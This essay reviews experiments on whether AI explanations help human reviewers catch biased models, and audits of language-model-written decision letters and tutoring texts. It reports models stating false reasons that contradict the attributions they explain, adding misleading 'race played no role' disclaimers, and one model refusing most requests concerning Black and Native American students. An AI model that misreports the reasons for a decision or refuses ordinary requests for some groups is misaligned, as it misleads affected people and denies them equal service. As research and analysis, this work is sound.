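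Participants' written comments suggest why. Some who were shown that a women's college counted against an applicant wrote that she "didn't go to a good college". People without explanations relied on their own ideas about which colleges were prestigious, and some marked down mixed colleges that the model treated as a plus. So the explanation gave participants a respectable-looking reason for the penalty. People who generally trusted AI more were also less likely to see the university model as unfair, but general trust made no significant difference when the model used applicants' sex.

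Kuhl and Bush (2025), in *When Bias Backfires*, found even less awareness. Their 294 participants played hiring managers and chose between two candidates at a time, each with a photograph and scores for experience, education, references and soft skills. In 20 of the 60 rounds, an "AI assistant" recommended one candidate. In the 14 of those rounds with a man and a woman, the assistant always recommended the man to some participants and always recommended the woman to others. Some participants also got a counterfactual explanation, for example that the assistant would have recommended candidate B if B's education score had been higher.

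Only 8 of the 294 participants detected the bias. The true number may be somewhat higher, because the researchers relied on an optional, open-ended question about whether participants had noticed anything about the tool.

The counterfactual explanations in this experiment were also false. The assistant had no trained model, and in mixed pairs its rule depended only on sex, so a better education score would have changed nothing. For a participant with the male-biased assistant, a faithful explanation would have been that candidate B needed to be a man. The experiment therefore can't show whether people notice a bias when a faithful counterfactual explanation reveals it. It does show that a plausible explanation can easily accompany a very crude bias without revealing it.

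### What reviewers do with what they see

In the loan experiment, noticing the bias didn't make decisions fairer. Participants who could see that the model penalised women for their sex became more likely to follow the model. Explanations lowered the participants' parity ratio by 0.13 when the model used sex and by 0.10 when it used university. In these two cases, participants approved fewer women, by 13 and 7 percentage points respectively, while approvals of men barely changed.

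Explanations also raised accuracy, by about 4 points for the model that used sex and 2 points for the one that used university. These gains are less reassuring than they sound, because Goyal and colleagues had assigned sex so that 60% of the men and only 40% of the women repaid on time, and used those shares to estimate the correct answers. A participant who approved fewer women would therefore tend to score as more accurate. Parity fell partly because participants learned a pattern that was true in the invented data.

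*The Effects of AI Biases and Explanations on Human Decision Fairness* (Wang, Liang and Yin, 2023) reports an experiment in which explanations had a similar effect on racial bias. Participants acted as travel agents bidding for one-night stays in New York. They saw the client's budget, which was $200 or $250, and Airbnb listings with 21 features, including the host's race. Four of the five groups also saw a model's prediction of the lowest price the host would accept. The model was strongly biased for two of these groups and weakly biased for the other two. In each pair, one group also saw a SHAP explanation, which coloured the features by their effect on the predicted price.

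Bids became less fair across racial groups when the model was more biased, and also when participants saw explanations. For the strongly biased model, the colours showed that a Black host lowered the predicted price. Participants had a financial reason to use this information, because they earned half the difference between the client's budget and a successful bid, and Black hosts in the data did charge less, about $135 a night on average against $162 for white hosts with similar listings. An explanation that exposes discrimination therefore also shows reviewers how to discriminate when their pay depends on predicting well.

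The 2024 experiment by Schoeffer and colleagues, discussed above, looks more favourable. They asked 600 people to read 14 short biographies and decide whether each described a professor or a teacher. Everyone got the same AI recommendations. One group saw no explanation, another saw highlighted words relevant to the job, such as "research", and the third saw highlighted words associated with gender, such as "husband". Both kinds of explanation were faithful, because the researchers had trained two models on separate vocabularies and chosen biographies on which the models agreed.

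Without explanations, participants mistook 41.3% of the women professors for teachers and 21.9% of the men professors, a gap of about 19 percentage points. The gap fell to 9.7 points when the explanation highlighted gendered words and grew when it highlighted job-related words. The recommendations were the same in both cases, so the choice of highlighted words changed the gap, and a company that controls the explanation could take advantage of this.

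Neither kind of explanation improved accuracy, which was 59.5% without explanations, 56.9% with job-related words and 58.0% with gendered words. These differences weren't statistically significant. The tool alone was right about 8 of the 14 biographies, or 57%. Participants corrected more mistakes than they introduced, but explanations didn't improve that ratio. With gendered words, they classified more women as professors and more men as teachers, whether or not this was correct.

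Gallaga reports in *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a University of Texas summary, that participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the tool when they saw gendered words than job-related ones. Maria De-Arteaga, one of the researchers, says in the same article that explanations don't lead to "better quality decisions or fairer decisions". This seems to conflict with the halved gap, unless decisions count as fairer only when they come from telling right recommendations from wrong ones.

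The experiment's design also allowed participants to reverse stereotyped recommendations at random without, on average, losing accuracy. Twelve of the 14 recommendations matched the stereotype that men are professors and women are teachers, and exactly six of those twelve were wrong. With a more accurate tool, random reversals would lower accuracy.

Random overrides would also have narrowed the gap, as a calculation that isn't in the paper shows. The tool mistook three of the four women professors for teachers and none of the three men, a gap of 75 points. If a participant reverses a share *r* of all recommendations at random, she mistakes 0.75 − 0.5*r* of the women professors and *r* of the men for teachers, so the gap is 0.75 − 1.5*r*. At *r* = 0.4 the gap is only 15 points, smaller than the participants' actual gap without explanations. At *r* = 0.5 her answers are random and the gap disappears.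 Raising *r* by 4.5 percentage points would narrow the gap by about 7 points. The gap was smaller with gendered words, but this is weak evidence that the explanation helped anyone judge the biographies.

### Telling reviewers about the bias

Organisations can also tell reviewers directly that a tool is biased. After participants had judged ten loan applicants, Goyal and colleagues told all of them that the model approved women at about 65% of the rate for men, and that this failed the four-fifths rule. Some participants in the university version also got a chart showing which colleges were most associated with women. Everyone then judged ten more applicants.

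The table shows how the participants' parity ratio changed. Asterisks mark changes that met the researchers' threshold for statistical significance. The researchers combined both university groups to measure the effect of explanations alone, so the combined figure appears twice.

| Comparison | Model uses sex | Model uses university, no college chart | Model uses university, with college chart |
|---|---|---|---|
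| Adding explanations, before any disclosure | −0.13* | −0.10* | −0.10* |
| Adding disclosure, without explanations | +0.09 | +0.04 | +0.06 |
| Adding disclosure, with explanations | +0.09 | +0.10* | +0.16* |
| Explanations and disclosure compared with neither | +0.01 | −0.03 | +0.03 |

Disclosure clearly helped people who saw explanations of the university model. They approved more women and rated the model as less fair. But most of this improvement only undid the harm from the explanations. People who had both explanations and disclosure were better at recognising that the model was unfair than people who had neither, but their decisions weren't significantly fairer.

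So a bank that already shows its loan officers feature attributions should probably also tell them about known biases and proxies. If a bank gives its officers neither, this evidence offers little reason to expect that adding both would make decisions fairer. Fixing the model might work better, if the bank has access to it.

The results for disclosure without explanations are less certain. With the college chart, participants rated the model 0.42 points less fair, but their parity ratio didn't change significantly. The groups without explanations had 45 to 51 people each, compared with 68 or 69 in the groups with them, so an effect was harder to detect. When the model used sex, the estimated improvement was 0.09 both with and without explanations. The results therefore don't show that disclosure works only with an explanation.

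Every participant also received some form of disclosure halfway through, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of disclosure from the effect of practice. Participants may have guessed what the researchers wanted after hearing that the model failed a discrimination test. A loan officer who got the same warning in a training session six months earlier might react much less than they did.

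Some participants knew about the bias but couldn't apply that knowledge to individual applicants. One suspected that Bryn Mawr was a women's college but didn't know how to spot a discriminatory prediction from the charts. Others struggled to remember which colleges were mixed. At least one trusted the model, writing that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

An explanation could deal with the memory problem by marking known proxies next to each applicant's data. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) goes further, proposing a method that estimates how many points bias added to or took from each applicant's score, flags the decisions that protected attributes changed, and explains why. This would show reviewers which cases to suspect, which a general warning can't do. However, the paper leaves two important steps to future work: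 finding proxies that nobody has identified yet, and testing whether the explanations change reviewers' decisions.

### Decisions after the tool is gone

A biased tool could do lasting harm if reviewers learn its bias and keep applying it on their own. Wang and colleagues tested this by taking the model away and asking for ten more bids. The bids no longer differed significantly in fairness across racial groups, whatever the model's level of bias and whether or not participants had seen explanations. (Goyal and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that the unfairness continued without the model, which is the opposite of what it found.)

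Kuhl and Bush did find an after-effect. Their participants made 20 decisions before using the assistant, 20 with it and 20 afterwards. Those who had seen only recommendations went on to favour the sex the assistant had favoured. Those who had also seen counterfactual explanations shifted in the opposite direction.

That reversal is hard to explain, since almost no one had noticed the bias and the explanations never mentioned sex. It also isn't clearly an improvement. The researchers had matched the candidates so that neither sex was much better qualified on average, so favoring women after using a male-biased assistant is still a preference based on sex.

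The two experiments may have produced different results because they measured decisions differently. Kuhl and Bush made participants choose between a man and a woman, so even a slight preference could change a decision. Wang and colleagues asked for prices and collected only half as many decisions after removing the model, so they could have missed a small effect. Their participants also had money at stake in each bid. With one result on each side, it is too early to say that people generally pick up the bias of the tools they use, or that explanations protect against this.

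### Clinicians with biased models

Expertise doesn't guarantee protection from a flawed AI tool, even if professionals might be better than the public at spotting a bad recommendation. In an experiment published in the medical journal *JAMA* in December 2023, Jabbour and colleagues asked hospital clinicians to diagnose patients from case descriptions with help from AI models, some of which made systematic errors. The biased models made the clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and explanations that highlighted parts of the chest X-ray didn't significantly reduce the harm. The experiment measured diagnostic accuracy, so it doesn't show whether explanations narrow gaps between groups of patients.

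Explanations may add little for experts even when the model is sound. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the image had influenced it. The last increase wasn't statistically significant. The surgeons went through these conditions in sequence, so part of any improvement could also have come from practice.

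### A favourable result that chance could explain

The most encouraging recent result comes from *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026), which tested a chart about the model's fairness. A line on the chart showed how much more often the model was right about one ethnic group than another when it predicted reoffending, and bars showed how much each input contributed to this difference.

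The researchers recruited 48 people in the United States, with equal numbers of Black and white men and women. Participants decided whether to grant parole to people whose profiles came from COMPAS records, a set of US criminal justice data. To remove the bias in those records, the researchers copied each criminal history across race and sex groups, so that every group had the same rate of reoffending.

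Each participant made 8 decisions alone, 16 with an AI recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and a fairness chart. The order of these three conditions varied. The numbers double because the researchers wanted to cover every combination of sex, race, reoffending, recommendation and level of bias.

For each participant, Daish and colleagues calculated the absolute difference in accuracy between male and female parole candidates, and between Black and white ones. The average difference by sex was 24.5 percentage points when participants worked alone, 17.2 with recommendations and 11.0 with fairness charts. The average difference by race fell from 26.6 to 16.7 to 11.1. Overall accuracy stayed at about 60%.

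However, an absolute gap shrinks automatically as people make more decisions. A participant with no bias might be right 60% of the time about both men and women. In the 8-decision condition, she judges four men and four women. If she happens to be right about three of the men and two of the women, her gap is 25 points. This counts as bias under the measure, and a gap in the other direction doesn't cancel it out.

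The size of this effect can be calculated as follows, though these figures don't come from the paper. Let *X* and *Y* be the numbers of correct decisions about two groups of *n* people each, where each decision has a 60% chance of being right. For *n* = 4, the chances of getting 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 right are 2.6%, 15.4%, 34.6%, 34.6% and 13.0%. The average absolute difference between *X* and *Y* is then 1.07 decisions out of 4, or 26.7 percentage points. It falls to 19.2 points for *n* = 8 and 13.7 points for *n* = 16.

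The same calculation applies to the gap in how often participants granted parole to people who later reoffended. Only half of the candidates reoffended, so this gap is calculated from 2, 4 or 8 decisions per group. The table assumes that an unbiased participant also judges 60% of reoffenders correctly.

| Average absolute gap, in percentage points | Alone, 8 decisions | With AI, 16 decisions | With AI and fairness chart, 32 decisions |
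|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: expected from chance alone | 26.7 | 19.2 | 13.7 |
| Accuracy: reported by sex | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Accuracy: reported by race | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Wrongly granted parole: expected from chance alone | 36.5 | 26.7 | 19.2 |
| Wrongly granted parole: reported by sex | 36.6 | 27.1 | 18.2 |
| Wrongly granted parole: reported by race | 34.4 | 26.0 | 19.8 |

Chance alone reproduces the reported pattern almost exactly. The accuracy gaps are all slightly smaller than the calculation predicts, possibly because both groups contained equal numbers of reoffenders. A participant who tends to deny parole will then be right about reoffenders and wrong about the others in both groups, so her accuracy in the two groups will be more similar.

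Daish and colleagues anticipated the problem. They report that they ran a simulation before the experiment and found that the different numbers of decisions had no significant effect on variability. But they describe the simulation only briefly and don't give the gaps it produced, so its result is hard to reconcile with the calculation above. They may have simulated signed gaps, which average zero for an unbiased participant however many decisions she makes, or the simulation may have been too small to detect the difference.

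The statistical tests in the paper don't resolve this. Someone who makes 8 decisions has a larger expected absolute gap than someone who makes 32, so a test can correctly find a difference between the conditions even if nobody is biased. The researchers used absolute gaps because one participant's bias against men could otherwise cancel out another's bias against women. That is reasonable, but they could have kept the measure and compared equal numbers of decisions, or subtracted the gap expected from chance.

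The paper also reports that fairness charts made decisions to deny parole more accurate. The share of denials that were correct averaged 45.3% when participants worked alone, 53.5% with recommendations and 62.8% with fairness charts. But half of the candidates reoffended and participants were right about 60% of the time, so more than half of all denials combined must have been correct in every condition. The average could be as low as 45.3% only because the researchers calculated a percentage for each participant and then averaged those percentages. Someone who denied parole once and was wrong scores 0%, and such extreme scores are more common when people make 8 decisions than when they make 32. Some of the improvement may therefore have the same cause as the shrinking gaps.

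It is also unclear how the charts could have helped. The researchers generated their contents with random numbers, and the AI's recommendations were right exactly half the time. This let the researchers control how much bias each chart showed, but it meant that the charts contained no information about which recommendations were wrong. Participants agreed with the AI about as often with the charts as without them, and they found the system significantly harder to use. The researchers say they don't know why behaviour became fairer. Fairness charts may still be useful, and a test with a real model and equal numbers of decisions would be well worth running.

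### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from whether the explanation shows a protected attribute or a proxy. People objected to a model that openly used sex, but they often accepted a women's college as a sign of a poor education. This difference doesn't explain all of the disagreement. In the biography experiment, gendered words led to smaller gaps between women and men, while in the loan experiment people objected to the use of sex and still approved fewer women.

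The format of the explanation may be the reason. The loan explanation was a bar chart with sex among several financial inputs, which encouraged people to add up the bars. After the disclosure, one participant sided with the model because an applicant seemed to have "more negatives than positives", although the positives would have outweighed the negatives without the bar for her sex. The biography explanation highlighted words such as "she", which looked irrelevant to whether someone was a professor and gave people a reason to reject the recommendation. The two experiments also differed in task and in how often the tool was wrong, so this is a guess.

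The choice of outcome matters at least as much. When the loan model used sex, explanations helped people notice bias and improved accuracy, but did not raise the parity ratio. In the biography experiment, gendered words halved one error-rate gap without improving accuracy or discernment. A vendor could describe either experiment as a success by reporting only a favorable result. For deciding whether to give reviewers explanations, the most useful comparison is with reviewers who see the same recommendations without explanations, using error rates for each demographic group and the shares of right and wrong recommendations that reviewers override.

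## Experiments and audits of explanations tailored to the reader

In the experiments above, everyone in a group saw the same kind of explanation. Language models make it easy to write a different one for each reader, so a bank could send every refused applicant a letter suited to her knowledge and circumstances. Tailoring is worthwhile only if it helps readers understand more, and fair only if different groups of readers get explanations that are about equally accurate and useful.

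### Which differences between readers matter

For *User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (2024), Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues asked 149 people to check an AI tool that sorted internet comments into toxic and non-toxic. A bar chart showed the ten words that had most influenced the prediction for each comment. The researchers recorded participants' age, gender, experience with AI and scores on five personality traits. They looked at how these related to participants' engagement in finding the tool's mistakes, their trust in it, how well they felt they understood the explanations, and how well they actually did.

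Very few of the characteristics mattered, and only age and openness, one of the personality traits, were related to actual understanding. Even these two results could be partly luck, because eight characteristics and four outcomes make 32 possible relationships, and one or two would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance alone. The researchers question whether it is worth personalising explanations by such fine-grained characteristics.

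All participants in this study saw the same explanations, so it tested the assumption behind tailoring rather than tailored explanations. They also all had the same task, so the results are not evidence against tailoring explanations by role.

Readers' prior knowledge is a more obvious basis for tailoring than personality, but there is little evidence on it. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) describes a tool that makes technical analyses of language models easier to follow. Eighteen computer science students used it and answered nine multiple-choice questions. Students with more experience of language models scored somewhat higher, but the correlation of 0.30 wasn't statistically significant. With 18 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.47 to be significant, so the study can't show whether prior knowledge matters.

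### Felt understanding and tested understanding

Readers with little background seem to like having charts put into words. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people explanation charts from seven decision scenarios, with and without text written by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. The text raised participants' ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points and their trust by 0.26 points, both on five-point scales. The gain appeared in all seven scenarios and was largest for people who had seen the fewest such charts.

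Truss and colleagues measured how well people felt they understood, but did not test whether their understanding was correct. People who felt they understood more also tended to trust the AI more. A fluent text about a badly biased model could well increase both this feeling of understanding and trust.

He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, studied how people use explanations that respond to their questions. Their 306 participants judged whether loan applicants were creditworthy, first alone and then with an AI's advice. Some participants had a dashboard with several kinds of explanation. Others got the same kinds in a conversation, where they could pick from questions such as what the smallest change to the applicant's profile would be that reversed the prediction. In another version, language-model agents ran the conversation and participants could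 ask questions in their own words.

Participants understood the system better and trusted it more with the conversation than with the dashboard, although the improvements were limited. They clearly over-relied on the AI with both, and the language-model agents made this worse. He and colleagues suspect an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people think they understand a mechanism better than they do, but the experiment doesn't establish that cause. The results suggest that a bank shouldn't choose between explanations by asking its loan officers which one they find clearest, because the one they prefer could lead them to accept more wrong recommendations than the others would.

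*Mind the Prompt* (Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that explains work plans for robots and people, for example on a building site. The system matches the level of detail, tone and format to the reader's expertise, distinguishing between AI experts, finance and management staff, and laypeople. In a test, 32 people each rated an explanation meant for people like them, then picked the settings they preferred and rated a new version.

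Across two case studies, participants gave 192 pairs of ratings. The second rating was higher in 85 pairs, lower in 53 and the same in 54. That is a modest result for explanations that people had specified themselves, and the four finance and management staff gave lower second ratings more often than higher ones. But the first question asked how appropriate the tone, detail or format was, while the second asked whether it was better than before. Someone who found both versions excellent might answer 5 and then 3, which would count as a drop.

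Most participants said that the new version helped them understand the plan, but again nobody tested their understanding. The adaptation may also have been slight. Five computer scientists tried to guess which of three kinds of reader each explanation was meant for. They were right 50% of the time in one case study and 62% in the other, compared with the 33% expected from chance. They did worst on explanations for laypeople, recognising only 37% and 23% of them. If specialists can't tell that a text was written for laypeople, it is probably still too technical for laypeople.

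### Comparing the letters that different groups receive

*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) examines whether a language model serves groups equally when it turns feature attributions into a letter. It sets aside whether the original decision was fair, which is a separate question because a fair decision can have an unfair explanation and vice versa.

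The researchers used four public datasets on German loan applicants, Saudi employees, Portuguese secondary-school students and American law students. For each dataset, they trained a simple model without protected attributes to predict a bad outcome, such as default or failing the bar exam. They attached an adverse decision to each prediction, such as refusing a loan or, hypothetically, a promotion or a law school place. They then computed SHAP attributions for 100 people with adverse decisions from each dataset.

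Five language models wrote a letter of at most 250 words to each person. The models received the person's data, the three most influential factors with their SHAP values, and a statement that the decision hadn't used protected attributes. They wrote every letter under three conditions: with the person's protected attributes disclosed, with them withheld, and with one of them swapped, for example by presenting a woman as a man and changing nothing else.

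They checked whether the letters correctly reported the person's data, the order of the top three factors, and whether each factor had helped or hurt. They also recorded which facts each letter mentioned and how positive its wording was. Five comparisons between letters help identify what caused a difference.

| Comparison | Letters compared | What a difference shows |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Two groups, attributes disclosed | The groups receive different letters, for whatever reason |
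| Indirect | Two groups, attributes withheld | Other data about the people cause a difference |
| Disclosure | The same people, attributes disclosed and withheld | Disclosing the attributes changes the letter |
| Direct | The same people, one attribute true and swapped | The value of that attribute changes the letter |
| Value | People relabelled as members of a group, and its actual members | Other data cause a difference even under the same label |

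In one example, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, wrote letters to Saudi employees. The letters correctly stated whether the most important factor had helped or hurt for 34% of employees aged 21 to 30 and 67% of older ones (the total comparison). When the researchers presented the younger employees as older, the figure barely changed, from 34% to 32% (the direct comparison). Letters to these relabelled employees were also still less accurate than letters to employees who really were older, at 31% against 68% (the value comparison). Something else in the younger employees' data therefore caused the errors, rather than the model reacting to age.

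### Plausible falsehoods

The cause was work experience. In this dataset, having one to five years of experience counted in the employee's favour in every case, but GPT-4o mini described it as a disadvantage in 37 of 39 letters, reasoning that longer experience goes with "stability and commitment". This contradicts the attribution the model was supposed to explain, even though it sounds sensible.

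The same mistake mostly affected younger employees, because 69% of them had one to five years of experience, compared with 16% of older employees. It also affected women more often than men, since 53% of women and 26% of men had that much experience. The letters described the most important factor correctly for 37% of women and 70% of men. An employee who believed such a letter might wait years to fix something that had helped her.

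Van den Bulck and colleagues call these errors plausible falsehoods. In 86% of the cases where a letter got the direction of a factor wrong, it presented a favourable factor as a reason for the adverse decision. The two smallest models did this with more than half of all favourable factors, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 did it with 3%.

For a third of the Portuguese students assigned to remedial classes, the top three factors in the attribution all pointed towards passing, probably in part because the researchers flagged any student with at least a 10% predicted risk of failing. In these cases, two models from the French company Mistral presented favourable factors as risks. Some students who had never failed a class read that they had "faced challenges in the past".

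Students in poor health were in this situation more often than others (44% against 25%). Even without information about students' health, the larger Mistral model described the direction of the top factors correctly 83% of the time for students in poor health and 92% for healthier students. For the smaller model, the figures were 56% and 75%. This indirect comparison shows how a language model can still serve people in poor health worse when it has no information about their health.

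Withholding protected attributes sometimes made the explanations less accurate. GPT-4o mini occasionally replaced an employee's data with the value most common among successful employees, then used that value as a reason. For example, it told people who had received job offers from elsewhere that they had received few. In one set of 38 cases, it did this 6 times with the protected attributes disclosed and 20 times with them withheld. For women, the share of data stated correctly fell from 96% to 84%. It isn't clear why omitting a line about gender or age would have this effect.

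### Disclaimers, health and tone

In other cases the protected attribute itself changed the letter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote to some rejected law school applicants that their gender and race had "played no role in this decision". It added this disclaimer for 38% of non-white applicants and 12% of white ones. When the researchers presented the non-white applicants as white, their share fell to 10%.

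The disclaimer took up space in a short letter. When race was disclosed, letters to non-white applicants mentioned 14.7% of the factors outside the top three, compared with 28.0% when it was withheld. The loss is small in absolute terms because the law dataset has only three such factors. Across 50 letters, there were 22 mentions instead of 42, a difference of 0.4 factors per letter.

The content of the disclaimer may matter more than its length. The prediction model didn't receive the applicant's race, but a model can still disadvantage a group through proxies, as with the hiring tool that wasn't given applicants' sex. A rejected applicant who suspects discrimination could read the disclaimer as proof that there was none. Non-white applicants, who would have the most reason to ask, received it most often.

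GPT-4o mini mentioned health in 28% of letters to students in poor health and 2% of letters to healthier students. Nearly half of these mentions presented health as a factor in the outcome, although the instructions stated that it wasn't. When the researchers changed the healthier students' health to "bad", the share of letters mentioning it rose from 2% to 44%.

The researchers also scored each letter's tone from −1 to 1 by subtracting the number of negative words from the number of positive words and dividing by the total of both. GPT-4.1's letters scored 0.37 for boys and 0.44 for girls. The gap disappeared when the model didn't know the student's sex, and girls' letters fell to the boys' level when the model was told the girls were boys. But the gap of 0.07 is small. In a letter with 20 positive or negative words, changing one from positive to negative lowers the score by 0.1. The word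 list also comes from research on product reviews, and it counts "risk" as negative even where the word only refers to the bank's category.

Some differences between groups were reasonable. Language models mentioned an applicant's university grades more often when they were good, and women in the law data more often had good grades, so their letters mentioned grades more often. Relabeling men as women did not have the same effect. Letters should report different facts about different people, but it is a problem if the label alone changes a letter or if the facts in it are wrong.

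### Which remedy works on which problem

The two kinds of problem need different remedies.

| Problem | Using a more faithful language model | Withholding protected attributes |
|---|---|---|
| False statements about the person's data or the factors | No significant differences with Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1 | Differences remained, and GPT-4o mini made more errors |
| Disclaimers, mentions of health and missing detail | Differences remained with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Mostly removed |
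| Less positive tone for some groups | Differences remained with GPT-4.1 | Mostly removed |

The groups' letters differed significantly except when the two most faithful models were used and attributes were withheld. Even then, the letters may still have differed, because most comparisons involved only about 50 people per group. If a fault appeared in 10% of one group's letters and 20% of the other's, a test of that size would miss the difference about 70% of the time.

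The number of significant results is also a poor guide to how widespread the problems are. Van den Bulck and colleagues report 34 differences in what the letters mentioned, half of them from Claude Sonnet 4.6. Nearly all of Claude's come from the law school disclaimer, which counts separately as a mention of gender, of race and of protected attributes in general. GPT-4o mini accounts for 11 of the 19 differences in faithfulness.

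The researchers worry that organisations with less money will send less faithful letters. Data protection is a better reason to expect this than price. A bank that doesn't want to send applicants' files to an outside company may run a small model on its own computers, and the small models in this study were the least faithful. Price alone seems unlikely to cause the problem. At the prices the researchers list, a letter with 2,000 tokens of instructions and 350 tokens of text would cost about half a US cent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a fortieth of a cent with GPT-4o mini, tiny amounts compared with a loan.

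No applicant read any of these letters, so their effect on appeals is unknown. A letter that gives the wrong reasons could lead someone to appeal on a hopeless ground or miss a good one. It is much less clear whether a slightly cooler tone has any effect.

### A test that finds unfairness everywhere

*Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026) asked five language models to justify decisions already made in 80 scenarios covering hiring, medical triage, credit and legal judgment. Each scenario had two versions that differed only in the person's name or demographic description, which gave 400 pairs of explanations. The study found statistically significant disparities within these pairs on all eight of its measures, including length, tone, hedging and reading level, with p-values below 10⁻⁶².

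These probabilities contain no information about bias. For each pair, Veldanda took the absolute difference in a score such as word count and tested whether the typical difference was above zero. An absolute difference can't be negative, and it is zero only if both explanations have exactly the same score, which is rare for texts written in response to different prompts. If all 400 pairs differ even slightly, this test must give a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁷, and several of the reported values are almost exactly that.

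The effect sizes have the same problem. The study divides the average absolute difference by the standard deviation of the absolute differences and calls a result of 0.8 or more "large". If names had no systematic effect and the differences between the two texts followed a normal distribution around zero, the average absolute difference would be 0.80 of that distribution's standard deviation, and the standard deviation of the absolute differences would be 0.60 of it. The effect size would then be 1.32. Random variation alone can therefore produce a larger effect size than any the study found for the full set of pairs, where they ranged from 0.46 to 0.86.

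A fair test needs a baseline from within one group, which the study doesn't report. If replacing one white man's name with another's changes the explanation by 30 words, then a 30-word difference between a white man and a Black woman is not evidence of bias. The parole experiment had the same flaw, because chance alone produces absolute gaps between groups, and those gaps looked like bias.

Veldanda also reports signed differences, in which random variation cancels out, and these are much less alarming. Explanations for women were on average 17 words longer than those for men and gave more separate reasons. Explanations for Muslims gave fewer reasons than those for Christians and had a slightly higher reading level. Only these four of the 25 results were significant, and chance would produce about one significant result. The comparison of Muslims and Christians used only eight scenarios.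 Explanations for racial minorities were about two words shorter than those for white people, but this difference wasn't significant. Tone didn't differ significantly for any group.

The study then instructed the two most variable models either to ignore personal characteristics or to give everyone equally detailed and respectful explanations. Neither instruction significantly reduced the differences in length, tone, hedging or reading level. Veldanda considers this result consistent with bias that the models acquired in training. It is equally consistent with ordinary variation, which there is no reason to expect an instruction not to discriminate to reduce. Both instructions did reduce differences in how much the explanation changes with the decision, by 78% to 95%, but Veldanda acknowledges that uniformly generic explanations would have the same effect.

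Some models were erratic in how much they wrote. When only the name or description changed, the length of explanations from Alibaba's Qwen3 32B changed by 74 words on average, compared with 13 for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Qwen3 sometimes wrote several paragraphs for one person and fewer than ten words for another in the same situation. This is unfair to the people who get the short explanations, even if every group gets them equally often.

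### Simpler lessons for some students

Education offers a clearer case of language models adapting content to group membership, because researchers asked the models to do so. In *LLMs are Biased Teachers*, Weissburg, Anand and colleagues (2024) tested nine models as tutors. The researchers gave each model only one characteristic of a student, such as "low-income" or "physically disabled". The model then had to choose the explanation that best suited the student's "experience and prior knowledge" from texts at up to five levels of difficulty, or write one.

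The models treated students differently for every set of characteristics the researchers tried, most for income and disability and least for sex and race. The direction wasn't consistent, as GPT-4o chose harder texts for disabled students than for others but wrote simpler ones for them. The content also differed, with GPT-4o explaining exchange rates to a low-income student through swapping apples for oranges and to a high-income student through international business and investments. Llama 3.1 405B refused more than 90% of requests to choose a text for Black and Native American students but less than 20% of the others, so an attempt to avoid stereotyping also led to unequal service.

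Weissburg and colleagues standardised their scores within each set of characteristics, so it is hard to tell how large the differences would seem to a student. Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding Disadvantage*, report differences in school grade levels. They gave four models detailed profiles of imaginary Indian and American students. With American profiles, GPT-4o mini's explanations of science and maths problems averaged 0.6 of a grade simpler for low-income than for high-income students, and 0.8 of a grade simpler for disabled than for other students. The gap between the most and least privileged combinations of characteristics reached 2.55 grades. Caste and race had no significant effect in most comparisons, and one model wrote harder texts for disabled students.

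These grades come from readability formulas, which are based on features such as the length of words and sentences. No student read the explanations, so neither study shows that anyone learned less. The formulas also measure little of an explanation's quality, as an example from Gupta and colleagues shows. In the example, a lamp and a capacitor are connected in series to a 200-volt supply, with 100 volts across the lamp. The explanation for a wealthy student at an elite college scored as university-level text, and the one for a poor, disabled student at a state college scored as middle-school text. Both explanations wrongly subtract the lamp's voltage from the supply's to get 100 volts across the capacitor. The two voltages are out of phase, so the correct figure is about 173 volts.

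The simpler version also leaves the problem unfinished. The researchers limited both texts to 512 tokens, and this one used up the space on basic definitions, while the other reached the end of the problem. As with the law school disclaimers, material that may be harmless or even helpful in itself displaced content the reader needed.

A later study suggests that newer models still have the problem. Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025), in *HALF*, repeated the task of choosing a text with eight models and gave each a fairness score from 0 to 1. The scores ranged from 0.20 to 0.87, with no clear relation to a model's size or quality. The researchers conclude that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, are less fair in education, but this seems to rest mainly on o4-mini, which scored 0.25. A very small model, Llama 3.2 3B, scored highest. A high score doesn't necessarily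 mean good teaching, since a tutor that ignored the student's description would treat all groups alike and get a perfect score.

### When tailoring and equality conflict

Models in the teaching studies had to infer what a student knew from her income, disability or college because they had no other information about her. A real tutor could use her answers to earlier questions. Weissburg and colleagues point out that their design resembles a first meeting, and that a system might correct itself as it learns more about the student. But an applicant who is refused credit usually gets only one letter, so the system has no chance to do this. A bank knows a lot about her finances and almost nothing about how well she understands credit scoring, so a language model told to adapt its explanation to her will tend to guess from the personal details it has.

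Withholding those details is the obvious precaution, but Van den Bulck and colleagues note that an explanation of a medical decision may make no sense without the patient's age or sex. The precaution is also imperfect, because language models can infer protected attributes from names, schools and writing style. And an organisation needs to know who belongs to which group to check whether its letters serve groups equally. The auditor and the writer of the letters should therefore work from separate data, and only the auditor should see the protected attributes.

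Many useful adaptations don't require the language model to have any personal information. A bank can translate a finished letter, or convert it for a screen reader, without changing the reasons in it. It could also send everyone the same basic letter and let applicants request a shorter version or ask a chatbot questions. An auditor could then compare the basic letters across groups. But some of the inequality would move from the letters to the follow-up questions because, as Truss and colleagues observe, conversational systems rely on people knowing which questions to ask. For example, applicants who have never heard of proxies won't ask whether one affected their decision.

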